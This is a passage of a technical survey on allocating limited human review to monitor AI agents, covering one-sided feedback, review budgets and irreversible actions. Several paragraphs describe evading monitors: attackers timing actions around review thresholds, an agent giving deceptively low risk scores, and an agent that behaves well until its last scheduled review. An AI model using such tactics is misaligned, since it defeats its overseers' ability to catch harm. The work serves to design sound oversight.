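Skalse and colleagues also let the query probability q change from round to round, depending on the prompt and everything seen so far, so the monitor could ask more often about the cases it finds hardest. The noise term in the regret bound then contains the sum of 1/q over all rounds. For a fixed expected number of queries, this sum is smallest when q is constant. If the monitor queries half of the prompts at 1.5 percent and the other half at 0.5 percent, it makes as many queries as at a constant 1 percent, but the sum is a third larger because the rarely queried prompts add more to it than the others save.

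This argument shows only that a constant rate gives the best upper bound. A cleverer analysis might favour another strategy, but the lower bounds rule out any large improvement. In the biased-coin example, every label gives the same tiny amount of information, so it does not matter in which rounds the monitor asks for labels.

Choosing which rounds to label helps in less hostile conditions. Castro and colleagues ask for a label with a probability of roughly 4x(1 − x), where x is the weighted share of rules that predict "unsafe". The monitor almost always asks if the rules are evenly split, and asks about 4 percent of the time if rules with 99 percent of the weight agree. This keeps Hedge's worst-case guarantee and needs far fewer labels on easy streams. But the worst case still requires labels on a constant share of the rounds, which a fixed budget may not cover.

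Both methods also must be able to query any case. A monitor that receives labels only for cases it has flagged cannot check a random sample of the ones it let through.

### Queries answered before acting

Reviewers who answer before the system acts can determine its action as well as provide training data. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, give the example of a platform that decides whether to flag each post as harmful and can send at most k posts to human experts. For each post sent, the expert names the best action and the platform takes it. Russo and colleagues therefore count a query as the best possible decision, whereas Skalse and colleagues count it as a failure.

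Such a query can make regret negative on its round, because the expert never errs and the best fixed rule sometimes does. Suppose first that the platform also learns every correct answer afterwards. Let G be the number of errors the best fixed rule makes beyond those made by always taking the best action. Hedge's regret is then at most about (ln N)/η + ηG. If the platform picks its k queries at random from T posts, they avoid about (k/T)G errors relative to the fixed rule. Setting η = k/T cancels the two G terms and leaves a regret of at most about T ln N/k. With 32 rules, a million posts and 10,000 queries, that is about 350 errors, compared with about 1,300 for Hedge alone.

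The adversary therefore cannot gain much either way. If the best fixed rule often errs, the expert's answers help a lot, and if it rarely errs, Hedge finds it with little loss.

When the platform gets feedback only from its queries, the optimal regret is of the order of T/√k or T²/k², whichever is smaller. The first is the familiar rate for label-efficient prediction. The second is smaller only when k exceeds about T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million posts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 3,000 queries give a regret of about 18,000 whether the answers come before or after the decision. Getting the answers first reduces regret from about 5,800 to 1,100 with 30,000 queries, and from about 3,200 to 100 with 100,000. A company that can review only 0.3 percent of its cases therefore reduces its regret little by getting answers before it decides, although each answer may still prevent harm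 in the case it concerns.

### Coverage of the cases that matter

Every guarantee in this section concerns an average over all cases, and dangerous cases are usually rare. If 2 percent of prompts are unsafe, a monitor that always answers "safe" has 98 percent coverage but catches no unsafe prompts. The WildGuardMix monitor can also return a set containing both "safe" and "malicious use". This counts as a success if either label is right, but it doesn't determine whether to block the prompt.

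Skalse and colleagues also propose an adaptive version of their algorithm. Measured coverage often exceeds the target, which makes the sets larger than necessary, so this version estimates its past coverage from the queries and adjusts β. If the target is 0.8 and coverage over the first half million prompts was 0.9, it lowers β to 0.7 for the next half million. Average coverage may then match the target, but good performance on early prompts offsets misses on later ones, as it does for Christiano's predictor. The average can hide this decline, which leaves the monitor weaker against attacks that come late.

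One remedy is to measure errors on safe and unsafe cases separately, as Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor checks a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm when another model's safety score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using labeled examples, and the monitor needs no more labels after that. The threshold limits either the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm or the share of unsafe outputs that don't. To keep false alarms to 5 percent using 999 safe examples, for instance, they choose the highest threshold that flags at most 49 of them.

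This needs far fewer labels than querying 10,000 prompts in a million, but unlike the online methods, it assumes that the labeled examples are exchangeable with the outputs the monitor will check, meaning that any ordering of the combined data is equally likely. If attackers start disguising their requests after the company has set the threshold, the guarantee no longer applies, and the company may not notice without new labels. Limiting false alarms also doesn't limit how many unsafe outputs the monitor misses. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitor caught fewer than 80 percent of the unsafe ones because the safety score was not accurate enough.

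A company could instead use random queries to learn which rule misses the fewest dangerous prompts, but then only labels on dangerous prompts help. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are dangerous, and 32 rules raise about the same number of false alarms. A random 1 percent sample contains about ten dangerous prompts. With n = 1,000 dangerous prompts, N = 32 rules and m = 10 useful labels, the bound n√((2 ln N)/m) guarantees only that the monitor misses at most about 833 more dangerous prompts than the best rule would.

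## A monitor that learns the truth only about what it flags

A monitor that can request labels at random sometimes learns about cases it would have let through. Many monitors instead send only suspicious actions to a reviewer, and nobody checks the rest. The reviewer corrects each false alarm, but the monitor gets no feedback on a harmful action it misses, so it lets the next one of the same type through as well.

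Helmbold, Littlestone and Long formalized this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. The learner predicts 0 or 1 for each input and sees the correct label only when it predicts 1, just as someone finds out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. For a monitor, the label 1 means that an action is harmful, and predicting 1 means flagging the action for review. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out that this differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a learner always sees the loss of the option it chose. In apple tasting, the learner can work out the loss of both options when it flags an action, but learns neither when it lets the action pass.

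### Turning full feedback into one-sided feedback

Helmbold and colleagues gave a general recipe. It starts with a deterministic learner that needs to see every label, such as the halving algorithm. On any sequence that some rule in the class labels correctly, this learner makes at most M₊ needless reviews (flags on safe actions) and at most M₋ misses (harmful actions that it lets pass). The monitor runs this learner for T rounds with two changes:

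1. If the learner would let an action pass, the monitor flags it anyway with probability √(M₋/T).
2. The learner updates only on the labels that come back from the reviewer.

The expected number of mistakes is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

Raman and colleagues count three kinds of mistake in their proof. The learner's own flags cause at most M₊ needless reviews. Random flags, made at a rate of √(M₋/T), cause at most T × √(M₋/T) = √(T × M₋) more. By the M/p formula for random review, the expected number of misses is at most M₋ divided by that rate, which is also √(T × M₋).

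Suppose M₊ and M₋ are both 5 and the agent takes a million actions. The monitor flags about 0.22 percent of the actions it would otherwise let pass. In expectation, it requests up to about 2,240 needless reviews and makes up to about 2,230 misses, or about 4,500 mistakes in total. With full feedback, the same learner would make at most 10 mistakes.

The recipe requires knowing T in advance. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) instead describes letting the probability of a random flag decay over time.

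### What the count adds together

The bound counts an unnecessary review and a missed harm as one mistake each, so the flagging rate that minimises total mistakes is wrong for most companies. Whatever the rate, the number of random flags multiplied by the number of misses is about T × M₋, or 5 million in the example, so a company can reduce one only by increasing the other.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless review, the best rate is ten times as high, at 2.2 percent. The monitor then causes about 22,400 needless reviews and 220 misses, which together are as bad as about 44,000 needless reviews. At the original rate, the total would be about 225,000. To bring the expected misses down to ten, the monitor would have to flag a third of everything it would otherwise let pass.

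Correct flags also take up reviewers' time, but the theory doesn't count them. If 2 percent of a million actions are harmful, a perfect monitor makes no mistakes but still sends its reviewers 20,000 actions.

### Effective width

Under full feedback, the worst-case number of mistakes for a class of rules either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds. Raman and colleagues proved that one-sided feedback adds an intermediate possibility, growth with √T, and they found the quantity that determines which of the three applies.

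The effective width W of a class is based on the trees that define the Littlestone dimension, except that each path ends as soon as it contains w "harmful" labels. W is the smallest w for which the class cannot shatter such trees of unlimited depth. For a monitor with full feedback, W − 1 is the number of misses it must risk to keep its needless reviews below some fixed limit.

If W is 1, the number of mistakes can be kept below a fixed limit, however long the run. If W is 2 or more but finite, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes grows with √T. It is at least √((W − 1)T)/8 in long runs, and at most 2√((W − 1)T) plus a constant. If W is infinite, which happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the number grows in proportion to T.

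| What the monitor has to learn | Mistakes with full feedback | Effective width | Limit for a million actions with one-sided feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful type among infinitely many | 1 | 2 | about 2,000 |
| Five harmful types among infinitely many | 5 | 6 | about 4,500 |
| One safe type among infinitely many | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of 1,024 tests is correct | at most 10 | 1 | at most 1,023 |
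| A cutoff on a continuous risk score | no limit | infinite | no useful limit |

Raman and colleagues' main example is the class with one harmful type. With full feedback, a monitor can let everything pass until it receives a harmful label, and it makes one mistake. With one-sided feedback, that strategy never reveals the harmful label, and flagging every new type instead may waste a review on each one.

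One compromise for a million actions is to flag a type of action only after letting it pass 1,000 times. The harmful type then gets through at most 1,000 times. Each needless review comes after 1,000 actions that the monitor let pass, so there can be at most 1,000 needless reviews. Raman and colleagues prove that this method makes at most 1 + 2√T errors of both kinds combined over T actions, which is 2,001 here.

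In the reverse case, where one type is safe and all others are harmful, the monitor can flag everything until it finds the safe type. It makes a single mistake, but a reviewer may have to read nearly every action.

### Why finite classes escape, and at what price

Every finite class has an effective width of 1, because the monitor can flag an action whenever at least one of the remaining rules classifies it as harmful. Like the enumeration algorithm, this method never misses a harmful action, and with 1,024 rules it causes at most 1,023 needless reviews.

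With a million rules, however, the limit is 999,999 needless reviews, nearly one for every action in a run of a million. If each rule names a different harmful type, waiting for repeats gives a smaller limit until the run reaches about 250 billion actions. So although the limit for a finite class stays constant in theory, one that grows with the square root of the run's length may be the better guarantee over any realistic run. Flagging at the first suspicion causes only needless reviews, while waiting can let harmful actions through.

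### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, Raman and colleagues' monitor works like Hedge. It flags an action with a probability close to the weighted share of rules that call it harmful, and never below a small minimum. When a flagged action's label comes back, the monitor divides each rule's loss by the probability of the flag, just as label-efficient prediction divides by the query rate. With N rules and T actions, its expected regret is at most 3√(T ln N). For 1,024 rules and a million actions, that bound is about 7,900, compared with 1,860 for Hedge when it sees every label.

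For a class with Littlestone dimension d, the best possible regret provably lies between √(dT/8) and 3√(dT ln T). The lower bound already holds under full feedback, so one-sided feedback does much less damage here than in the realizable case, where it can increase the number of mistakes from one to thousands. However, the regret bound doesn't limit the number of flags. If half of the weight is on rules that classify every action as harmful, the monitor flags about half of all actions.

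These methods use random flags, but a monitor can work without them. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that a deterministic learner can handle every class that is learnable with full feedback. For each rule, its method counts how often the monitor has let through an action that the rule classified as harmful. A rule's weight grows exponentially with this count, and the monitor flags an action when the rules that classify it as harmful have enough combined weight. A few rules can therefore trigger a review if the monitor has overridden them often enough.

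The resulting guarantee holds with certainty against both adaptive and oblivious adversaries. In the realizable case, the mistake bound for some classes grows by a factor of about √(log T). The increase is much larger if the best rule itself makes errors. If that rule makes 1,000 errors in a million actions, a randomised learner makes about 2,000 mistakes on a class with finite effective width above 1, and a deterministic one makes about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

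### Giving several answers at once

A monitor also gets one-sided feedback when it watches everything but only ever sees permitted behaviour. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a setting where the correct rule permits a set of labels and the learner may also answer with a set.

Suppose a monitor lists the accounts an agent may send its next payment to, and every payment it observes is legitimate. The monitor is wrong if the payment goes to an account missing from its list, and the payment reveals this error immediately. The monitor is also wrong if its list includes an account that the correct rule forbids, but this error may never be detected, because an account that receives no payments could be either forbidden or merely unused.

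Kosoy proves that the number of mistakes again either stays constant or grows as √T or T, up to logarithmic factors. A new version of the Littlestone dimension gives the exact number of mistakes for the best deterministic learner. The proofs cover only the realizable case.

Apple tasting is a special case in which the correct rule permits only the label 1 for a harmful action, and both 0 and 1 for a safe one. The monitor flags an action by answering "only 1" and lets it pass by answering "0 or 1". If the monitor answers "only 1" for a safe action, the adversary can show a 0 and expose the mistake. If it answers "0 or 1", the adversary can show a 1, which every rule permits, so the monitor learns nothing. Kosoy proves that the best deterministic learners for the two problems make exactly the same number of mistakes in the worst case.

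One of Kosoy's examples, translated back into apple tasting, shows that the large constant for finite classes is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 action types is harmful, and the adversary presents each type 1,024 times in a row, about 1.05 million actions in all. If a deterministic monitor never flags some type, the adversary makes that type harmful, and the monitor misses it 1,024 times. Otherwise, the monitor wastes at least one review on each of the 1,023 safe types. Either way it makes at least 1,023 mistakes, compared with one under full feedback.

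### Choosing the order of the cases

A monitor that works through a log of past actions can decide which to examine first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that gets all n cases at the start and chooses their order, but still sees a label only when it predicts 1.

This makes cutoffs on a continuous score easy to learn. The monitor flags the action with the highest score, then the next highest, and so on until a reviewer calls one safe. Every remaining action scores no higher, so it is safe too. The monitor has requested one needless review and missed no unsafe actions.

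Devale and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes in the realizable case can grow at only four rates: constant, at most logarithmic but unbounded, about √n, and proportional to n. It grows in proportion to n only if the VC dimension is infinite, so the learner no longer needs a finite Littlestone dimension to avoid this. In the agnostic case, a finite VC dimension gives regret of about √n, up to logarithmic factors.

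Whether the rate is √n or one of the two slower rates depends on the size of the largest set of cases in which any one might be the only harmful case, but all might also be safe. Devale and colleagues call this size the ∅-centered star number. If it is unbounded, choosing the order helps little. They consider 1,000 types of action with 1,000 copies each, where at most one type is harmful. The monitor can examine one copy of each type, wasting up to 1,000 reviews, or stop early and risk missing 1,000 harmful actions. They prove that every learner, even a randomised one, makes at least 666 mistakes on average in the worst case.

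Choosing the order of cases also requires delaying their review. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion. A monitor with such a delay could sort each batch by risk, but it would find harms only after they had happened.

### Missed harms that surface later, and those that never do

Real monitors often get less feedback than apple tasting assumes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in every 2,000. These reviewers cannot find harms in transcripts the monitors did not flag. A separate audit can fill this gap. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that sorts online content by quality. The system draws its false negatives from an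 audit stream and assigns each a cause, such as a badly calibrated score or an ambiguous policy.

In other respects the model is too pessimistic, because it assumes that a missed harm never comes to light. In practice a customer may complain, an account may fail to balance, or a colleague may notice something odd. OpenAI's staff, for example, escalate suspicious agent behaviour. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the company's monitor consistently outperformed these escalations. This comparison can reveal something the monitor missed only if an employee noticed it.

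Even occasional reports of missed harms help a great deal. *Contextual Online Learning for Multimedia Content Aggregation* (2015) analyses a recommendation system whose users give feedback only with some probability p. Its regret bound grows at the same rate as with constant feedback, but is about 1/p times as large. By the same reasoning, if each missed harm has a 10 percent chance of leading to a prompt report, a learner with M₋ = 5 makes at most 50 misses in expectation, however long it runs and without any random flags. The recipe of Helmbold and colleagues allowed about 2,230 misses in a million actions.

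Late reports are harder to use, because an action without a report may be safe or may have caused harm that nobody has noticed yet. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) studies this problem for AI systems that decide which facts to store. A stored fact counts as useless until the system uses it, which may happen much later. The analysis assumes that the developers know what share of the confirmations that facts are useful will arrive within a certain waiting time. A company would need to know the same about harms, for example that 60 percent surface within 90 days. It cannot calculate this share from its incident reports alone, because they leave out the harms that never surface.

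Incident reports are useless against harms of that type. Only deliberate checks can help, and only if the reviewer can recognise the harm. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI review for US food-assistance payments, includes errors that a reviewer could not recognise. If an applicant has income from an undisclosed job, the case documents don't show it, so the AI cannot flag the error and it remains uncorrected. A reviewer who checked the same documents in a random audit would label the payment correct, and the monitor would learn from that wrong label.

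## Spending a limited number of reviews on a stream of actions

The monitors described so far use reviews mainly to learn, but reviewing an action beforehand can also prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to assess an agent's actions while it is running, because its mistakes can be serious or irreversible and checking finished outputs does not reliably catch them. The agent has to wait for a decision before it acts, so a company with few reviewers must decide immediately whether to review each action.

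Suppose each action arrives with a risk score equal to the expected harm that a review would prevent. Reviewers can inspect k actions a month, and before seeing the next action, the company must either send them the current one or release it. With hindsight, the company would have reviewed the k actions with the highest scores. Here the competitive ratio is the total score of those k actions divided by the total score of the actions the company did review, in the worst case. Computer scientists study this as a case of the online knapsack problem, in which the k reviews are the knapsack's capacity.

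### Why the scores need limits

If scores can be arbitrarily high, no deterministic rule has a finite ratio. Suppose the company has three reviews, and up to four actions may arrive, with scores of 1, 1,000, 1 million and 1 billion, in that order. The adversary can end the month at any point. If the rule releases one of the first three actions, the adversary stops there, and the rule has caught at most a thousandth of what was possible. If the rule reviews all three, it has none left for the fourth, and catches a thousandth of what was possible. The adversary can replace the factor of 1,000 with any larger number, and against k reviews it needs k + 1 actions.

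According to *Online Unit Profit Knapsack with Untrusted Predictions* (2022), Marchetti-Spaccamela and Vercellis proved the general result, which holds even if every item is the same size. Randomising does not help much. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) reports that with a single review and n actions, no rule can guarantee more than a constant times 1/n of the highest score, and picking an action at random already achieves 1/n.

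### A bar that rises as the budget shrinks

A finite ratio is possible if all scores lie between a known minimum L and a known maximum U. Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose (2008), in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, found the best rule while studying how advertisers should spend a fixed budget on search ads. Applied to oversight, the rule sends an action to a reviewer if its score is at least

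(L/e) × (Ue/L)^z,

where z is the share of the reviews already used. When the formula gives less than L, the bar is L and every action qualifies. With 3,000 reviews and scores from 1 to 1,000, the bar rises as follows.

| Reviews already used | Lowest score that gets a review |
|---|---|
| 0 to 379 | 1 |
| 750 | 2.7 |
| 1,500 | 19 |
| 2,250 | 138 |
| 2,700 | 453 |
| 2,999 | 997 |

The competitive ratio is 1 + ln(U/L), or about 7.9 in this example. To see why, suppose the month ends after 1,500 reviews, with the bar at about 19. Every action the company released scored below that bar, so spending all 3,000 reviews on released actions would have caught less than about 57,500. Each action the company reviewed met the bar at the time, and those bars add up to about 7,300, so its reviews caught at least that much. The first total is about 7.9 times the second. If the best choice in hindsight includes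 some of the actions the company reviewed, the ratio can only be lower. The formula raises the bar at exactly the rate that keeps this ratio the same whenever the month ends.

The guarantee holds on every run, even against an adaptive adversary, but it assumes that each action uses only a tiny part of the budget, as one review does when the budget is 3,000 but not when it is three. Zhou and colleagues also proved that no rule, even a randomised one, has a lower ratio. Their adversary sends enough actions with the lowest score to use up the whole budget, then as many with a slightly higher score, and so on up to U, and may stop after any batch. The rule has to spend some reviews on each batch in case it is the last, which leaves fewer for the higher-scoring batches that may follow.

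Reviewing the first 3,000 actions has a ratio of 1,000, because those actions may all score 1 while 3,000 later ones score 1,000. The rising bar has a ratio of only 14.8 even if the highest possible score is a million times the lowest.

### What an eighth of the catchable risk means

A ratio of 7.9 means the company catches at least about an eighth of the risk it could have caught with perfect foresight. Suppose the scores are in pounds, and the 3,000 riskiest of a million actions together carry £800,000 of expected harm. The rule guarantees that reviewers see actions carrying at least about £100,000 of expected harm. Up to about £700,000 could get through, although the company had enough reviews to stop it. The other 997,000 actions add further expected harm, and no choice of 3,000 actions to review could have prevented all of it.

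This is a poor result for a safety system, but it is much better than choosing at random. Reviewing a random 0.3 percent of the actions would catch only about £2,400 of the £800,000 on average.

In the worst case, all million actions score 1. The rule reviews 380 of them, then raises its bar above 1 and saves the other 2,620 reviews for riskier actions that never arrive. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a simulation of an advertiser with $1,000 to spend. Their rule earned about 40 percent of the best possible profit, compared with a theoretical guarantee of 13 percent, but left $425 unspent. They then let the advertiser bid more whenever the remaining budget would cover all the remaining clicks at the higher price. This change nearly doubled the profit in that simulation and cannot do worse than the original rule, but it requires a forecast of future traffic. An oversight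 team could likewise review every action once it has more reviews left than actions it still expects.

### When the actions arrive in random order

The company can do far better if the adversary chooses the scores but not their order. With a single review, this is close to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. The best strategy is to reject the first 37 percent and then take the next applicant who is better than all of them. It finds the best applicant about 37 percent of the time, however many there are.

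Robert Kleinberg extended the idea to k choices in 2005. As Babaioff and colleagues describe it, his method splits the stream into two roughly equal halves and applies the same procedure to the first half, with at most k/2 reviews. It then uses the k/2-th highest score from the first half as the bar for the second, and selects every action that meets the bar until the reviews run out. Unlike the rising bar, it does not require L or U, but it does require the approximate length of the stream.

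*New Results for the k-Secretary Problem* (Albers and Ladewig, 2019) gives the guaranteed share of the best possible total as 1 − 5/√k, where k is the number of reviews. The loss is therefore at most 50 percent with 100 reviews, about 9 percent with the 3,000 in the running example, and 5 percent with 10,000. Kleinberg also proved that no rule's loss can shrink faster than 1/√k.

The loss shrinks as the budget grows because the first half becomes a better sample of the whole, which makes the bar much more accurate. On average, 50 of the 100 riskiest actions fall in the first half, but the number typically varies by about five, or 10 percent. Of the 10,000 riskiest actions, 5,000 fall there on average, and the number typically varies by about 50, or 1 percent.

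The formula gives a weak guarantee for small budgets and none for 25 reviews or fewer. Albers and Ladewig analysed a simpler rule with a stronger guarantee for small budgets. It releases the first part of the stream, sets a fixed bar at one of the highest scores in that part, and reviews the first k later actions that exceed the bar. With 100 reviews, it guarantees 75 percent of the best possible total.

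Random order is a reasonable assumption for thousands of unrelated requests from ordinary users. It fails if risky work comes in bursts or if an attacker can choose when to act. An attacker who knows that the company uses the simpler rule can act during the initial period, when nobody reviews anything. An attacker who knows that it uses Kleinberg's rule can wait until the second half of the month, use up the reviews with many actions that score just above the bar, and then send a far more dangerous one. If actions can wait, the company could hold them back and shuffle them to make the order random, but it does better to sort them by score and review the riskiest.

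### Advice that may be wrong

Between these two extremes, a company may have a forecast that is usually right but comes with no guarantee. Research on algorithms with predictions is about how to benefit from such a forecast without depending on it. An algorithm's consistency is its competitive ratio when the forecast is correct, and its robustness is the ratio it guarantees however wrong the forecast is.

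*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; revised from a 2018 conference paper) works this out for rent-or-buy. A skier who can rent for 1 a day or buy for 10 now also has a forecast of the number of days. If she trusts it completely, she buys on the first day if it predicts at least ten days, and otherwise never buys. She pays the least possible if the forecast is right. But if it predicts five days and the season lasts 1,000, she pays 1,000 instead of 10, and the ratio grows with the length of the season.

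The skier can instead let the forecast change the buying day without ruling out either option. She chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for at least ten days, she buys on day 10λ, and otherwise on day 10/λ, rounding up. Her ratio is at most 1 + λ if the forecast is right and 1 + 1/λ if it is wrong. The exact ratios for a price of 10 are slightly lower.

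| Trust in the forecast | Buying day if it predicts a long season | Buying day if it predicts a short season | Worst ratio, forecast right | Worst ratio, forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 1) | 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Some (λ = 0.5) | 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Strong (λ = 0.2) | 2 | 50 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Complete | 1 | never | 1 | no limit |

The most useful forecast is the cut-off, the lowest score among the k actions that the company would review with hindsight. Daneshvaramoli, Karisani and colleagues (2024) show in *Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack with Succinct Predictions* that a company can still do badly with a perfect forecast of this number. Suppose the cut-off is 10, and the month begins with 3,000 actions that score exactly 10, followed by 2,999 that score 1,000. A company that reviews everything at or above the cut-off spends all 3,000 of its reviews on the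 early actions and catches about a hundredth of the total score it could have caught.

Their solution is to spend at most half the budget on actions exactly at the cut-off and to review about half of the actions at each score above it. This guarantees half of the best possible total, and the guarantee no longer depends on the range of scores. No rule that knows only the cut-off can guarantee a larger share.

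To protect against a wrong forecast, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues split the budget, giving this method a share λ and the rising bar the rest. Here a larger λ means more trust in the forecast. The ratio is at most 2/λ if the forecast is right and (1 + ln(U/L))/(1 − λ) if it is wrong. With an equal split and scores from 1 to 1,000, the company catches at least 25 percent of the catchable risk if the forecast is right and 6 percent if it is wrong. If the company gives this method 90 percent of the budget, the figures are 45 percent and 1.3 percent. They also proved that no method using such a forecast can improve much on this trade-off.

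### When the advice comes from the AI system itself

Robustness is attractive for oversight because it does not depend on why a forecast is wrong. Kumar and colleagues assume nothing about the predictor, so their bound holds even if the predictor is trying to mislead. Before starting a long task, an agent could estimate how many risky actions it will need to take, or what the cut-off will be. The company could use that estimate to plan its reviews, and a dishonest estimate would worsen its results by no more than the robustness bound allows.

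But the AI system may also supply the risk scores, and no robustness bound covers errors in them. All of these models allow for wrong predictions about future items but assume that the algorithm receives each item's correct value when it arrives. If an agent gives a score of 1 to an action whose true expected harm is 1,000, the rising bar will release that action for most of the month, and the loss will be counted as 1 in the theorem.

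Small errors in the scores weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. If every score is within a factor of two of the true expected harm, the company may catch as little as half the harm the scores suggest, while the best possible total may be up to twice as large. The ratio then rises at most fourfold, from 7.9 to about 32. If the scores can be wrong by any amount, they are useless in the worst case. All the harm could come from a single action among a million that looks like the rest, and no rule with 3,000 reviews can guarantee more than a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

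A company can hedge against bad scores as it would against a bad forecast, by using half of its reviews on randomly chosen actions. These reviews would catch 0.15 percent of the harm on average, however misleading the scores were. Using the other half with the rising bar would still guarantee a ratio of about 16 if the scores were accurate. Over time, the random reviews would also show whether the scores are reliable.

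*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) provides some evidence on the quality of such scores. Turan tested a guard for coding agents on 125 actions, many of them ambiguous or deliberately disguised. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. To avoid releasing any dangerous action, the guard had to send nearly all the safe ones to a reviewer as well. A stronger language model improved the results only slightly.

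The test set was small and intentionally hard, so ordinary actions should be easier to score. Turan also found that the correct score can depend on the reviewer. Of three simulated reviewers, a cautious one called 45 of the actions safe and a pragmatic one called 87 safe. Competitive analysis assumes that each action has one true value, but these reviewers would disagree about it.

### How recent studies allocate human attention

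No published work appears to state a competitive ratio for human oversight of AI. Turan's study comes closest, since it treats reviewers' attention as a finite budget and uses a threshold to decide which actions to send them. But the threshold is fixed, and Turan chose it by comparing results on the labeled actions, so it has no guarantee for a different stream. In Turan's simulations, where reviewers tire, sending them every action was less safe than sending fewer. Three other studies from 2026 also replace the adversary with a statistical model.

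*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) considers an agent that builds something in T stages while a person can review its work only K times. The paper assumes that the agent's expected error grows with every stage since the last review, in the same way after each one, and that later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should then never shrink. For ten stages and three reviews, a good schedule might place the reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6. If reading took no effort, the gaps would be nearly equal, and if the effort rose steeply enough, all the reviews would come at the beginning.

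Luo and Ding tested several schedules on two tasks, using language models in place of human reviewers. In 40 tests on writing the related-work section of a scientific paper, average quality was 5.06 out of 10 with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, and 5.05 with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. The early schedule required about 38 percent less reading. In ten tests on building web pages, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave the best score, 7.74, but evenly spread reviews scored 7.56, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiments support early reviews mainly as a way to save reading time.

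Their model does not cover an agent that wants to avoid detection. With reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, such an agent could behave well for six stages and misbehave in the last four. Luo and Ding suggest placing one review at the end, which would help if the harm were still visible and reversible by then.

A company may also have to divide human labels among different kinds of work. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study this for estimates that combine cheap AI predictions with human answers. A question's difficulty is the variance in human answers that the AI predictions do not explain. If the difficulties are known, the best number of labels for each question is proportional to √(importance × difficulty / cost per label). In a survey with 68 questions, the hardest was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, so at equal importance and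 cost it should get about three times as many labels.

The difficulties are unknown in practice, so Ye and colleagues estimate them from the labels as they arrive, and give the next label to the question where it might reduce the error most for its cost. They prove that the loss from not knowing the difficulties in advance shrinks quickly as the budget grows. Their method needed up to 22.7 percent fewer labels than an equal division on synthetic data, and up to 4.5 percent fewer on the survey. The distribution of answers to a question can be unknown, but the method assumes that it stays the same. Because the method is designed to estimate averages accurately, it would help a company estimate how often each type of action goes wrong, but not decide which action to stop.

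Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, ask when to escalate from an AI judge to a human one. Suppose a company wants to know whether 1 or 2 percent of its model's responses violate a safety policy. Under their method, the company can get an AI verdict on each response, a human verdict, or an AI verdict followed by a human one if the first leaves enough doubt. The method tracks how strongly the evidence favours one rate over the other and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, it cost up to 39 percent less than using only humans or only the AI judge, whichever was cheaper.

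The basic version requires the company to know how often the AI judge errs in each direction. If the company does not know, Ham and colleagues have both the AI judge and a human assess a pilot sample, estimate the error rates from that sample, and allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. The guarantee no longer holds if later responses stop resembling the pilot sample, as with a monitor whose threshold comes from labeled examples.

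## Asking for help before an irreversible action

An agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards for the rest of its run and the other to low rewards. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't go back afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No algorithm can do better than guessing, so any guarantee about irreversible actions needs a further assumption.

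Most learning theory assumes that no error is permanent. Some models periodically return the agent to its starting point, and others assume that it can always get from any situation to any other. Other analyses ignore permanent damage by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its present situation. By that standard, an agent performs perfectly even if an earlier error has trapped it where every action is equally bad.

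If errors can be permanent, the agent must either know in advance which actions are dangerous or get help. In Christiano's model of catastrophes, the agent could not consult anyone during an episode. Plaut and colleagues allow this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, whose sequel is *Safe Learning*.

### Why the total regret has to shrink

Suppose the payoff in each round is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. An agent whose regret is √T has a total regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round, which is excellent by the usual standard of sublinear regret. But if the agent runs a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe in every round, it is practically certain to cause one within a million rounds. Even a total regret of 1, spread evenly over the million rounds, leaves only a 37 percent chance of avoiding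 catastrophe.

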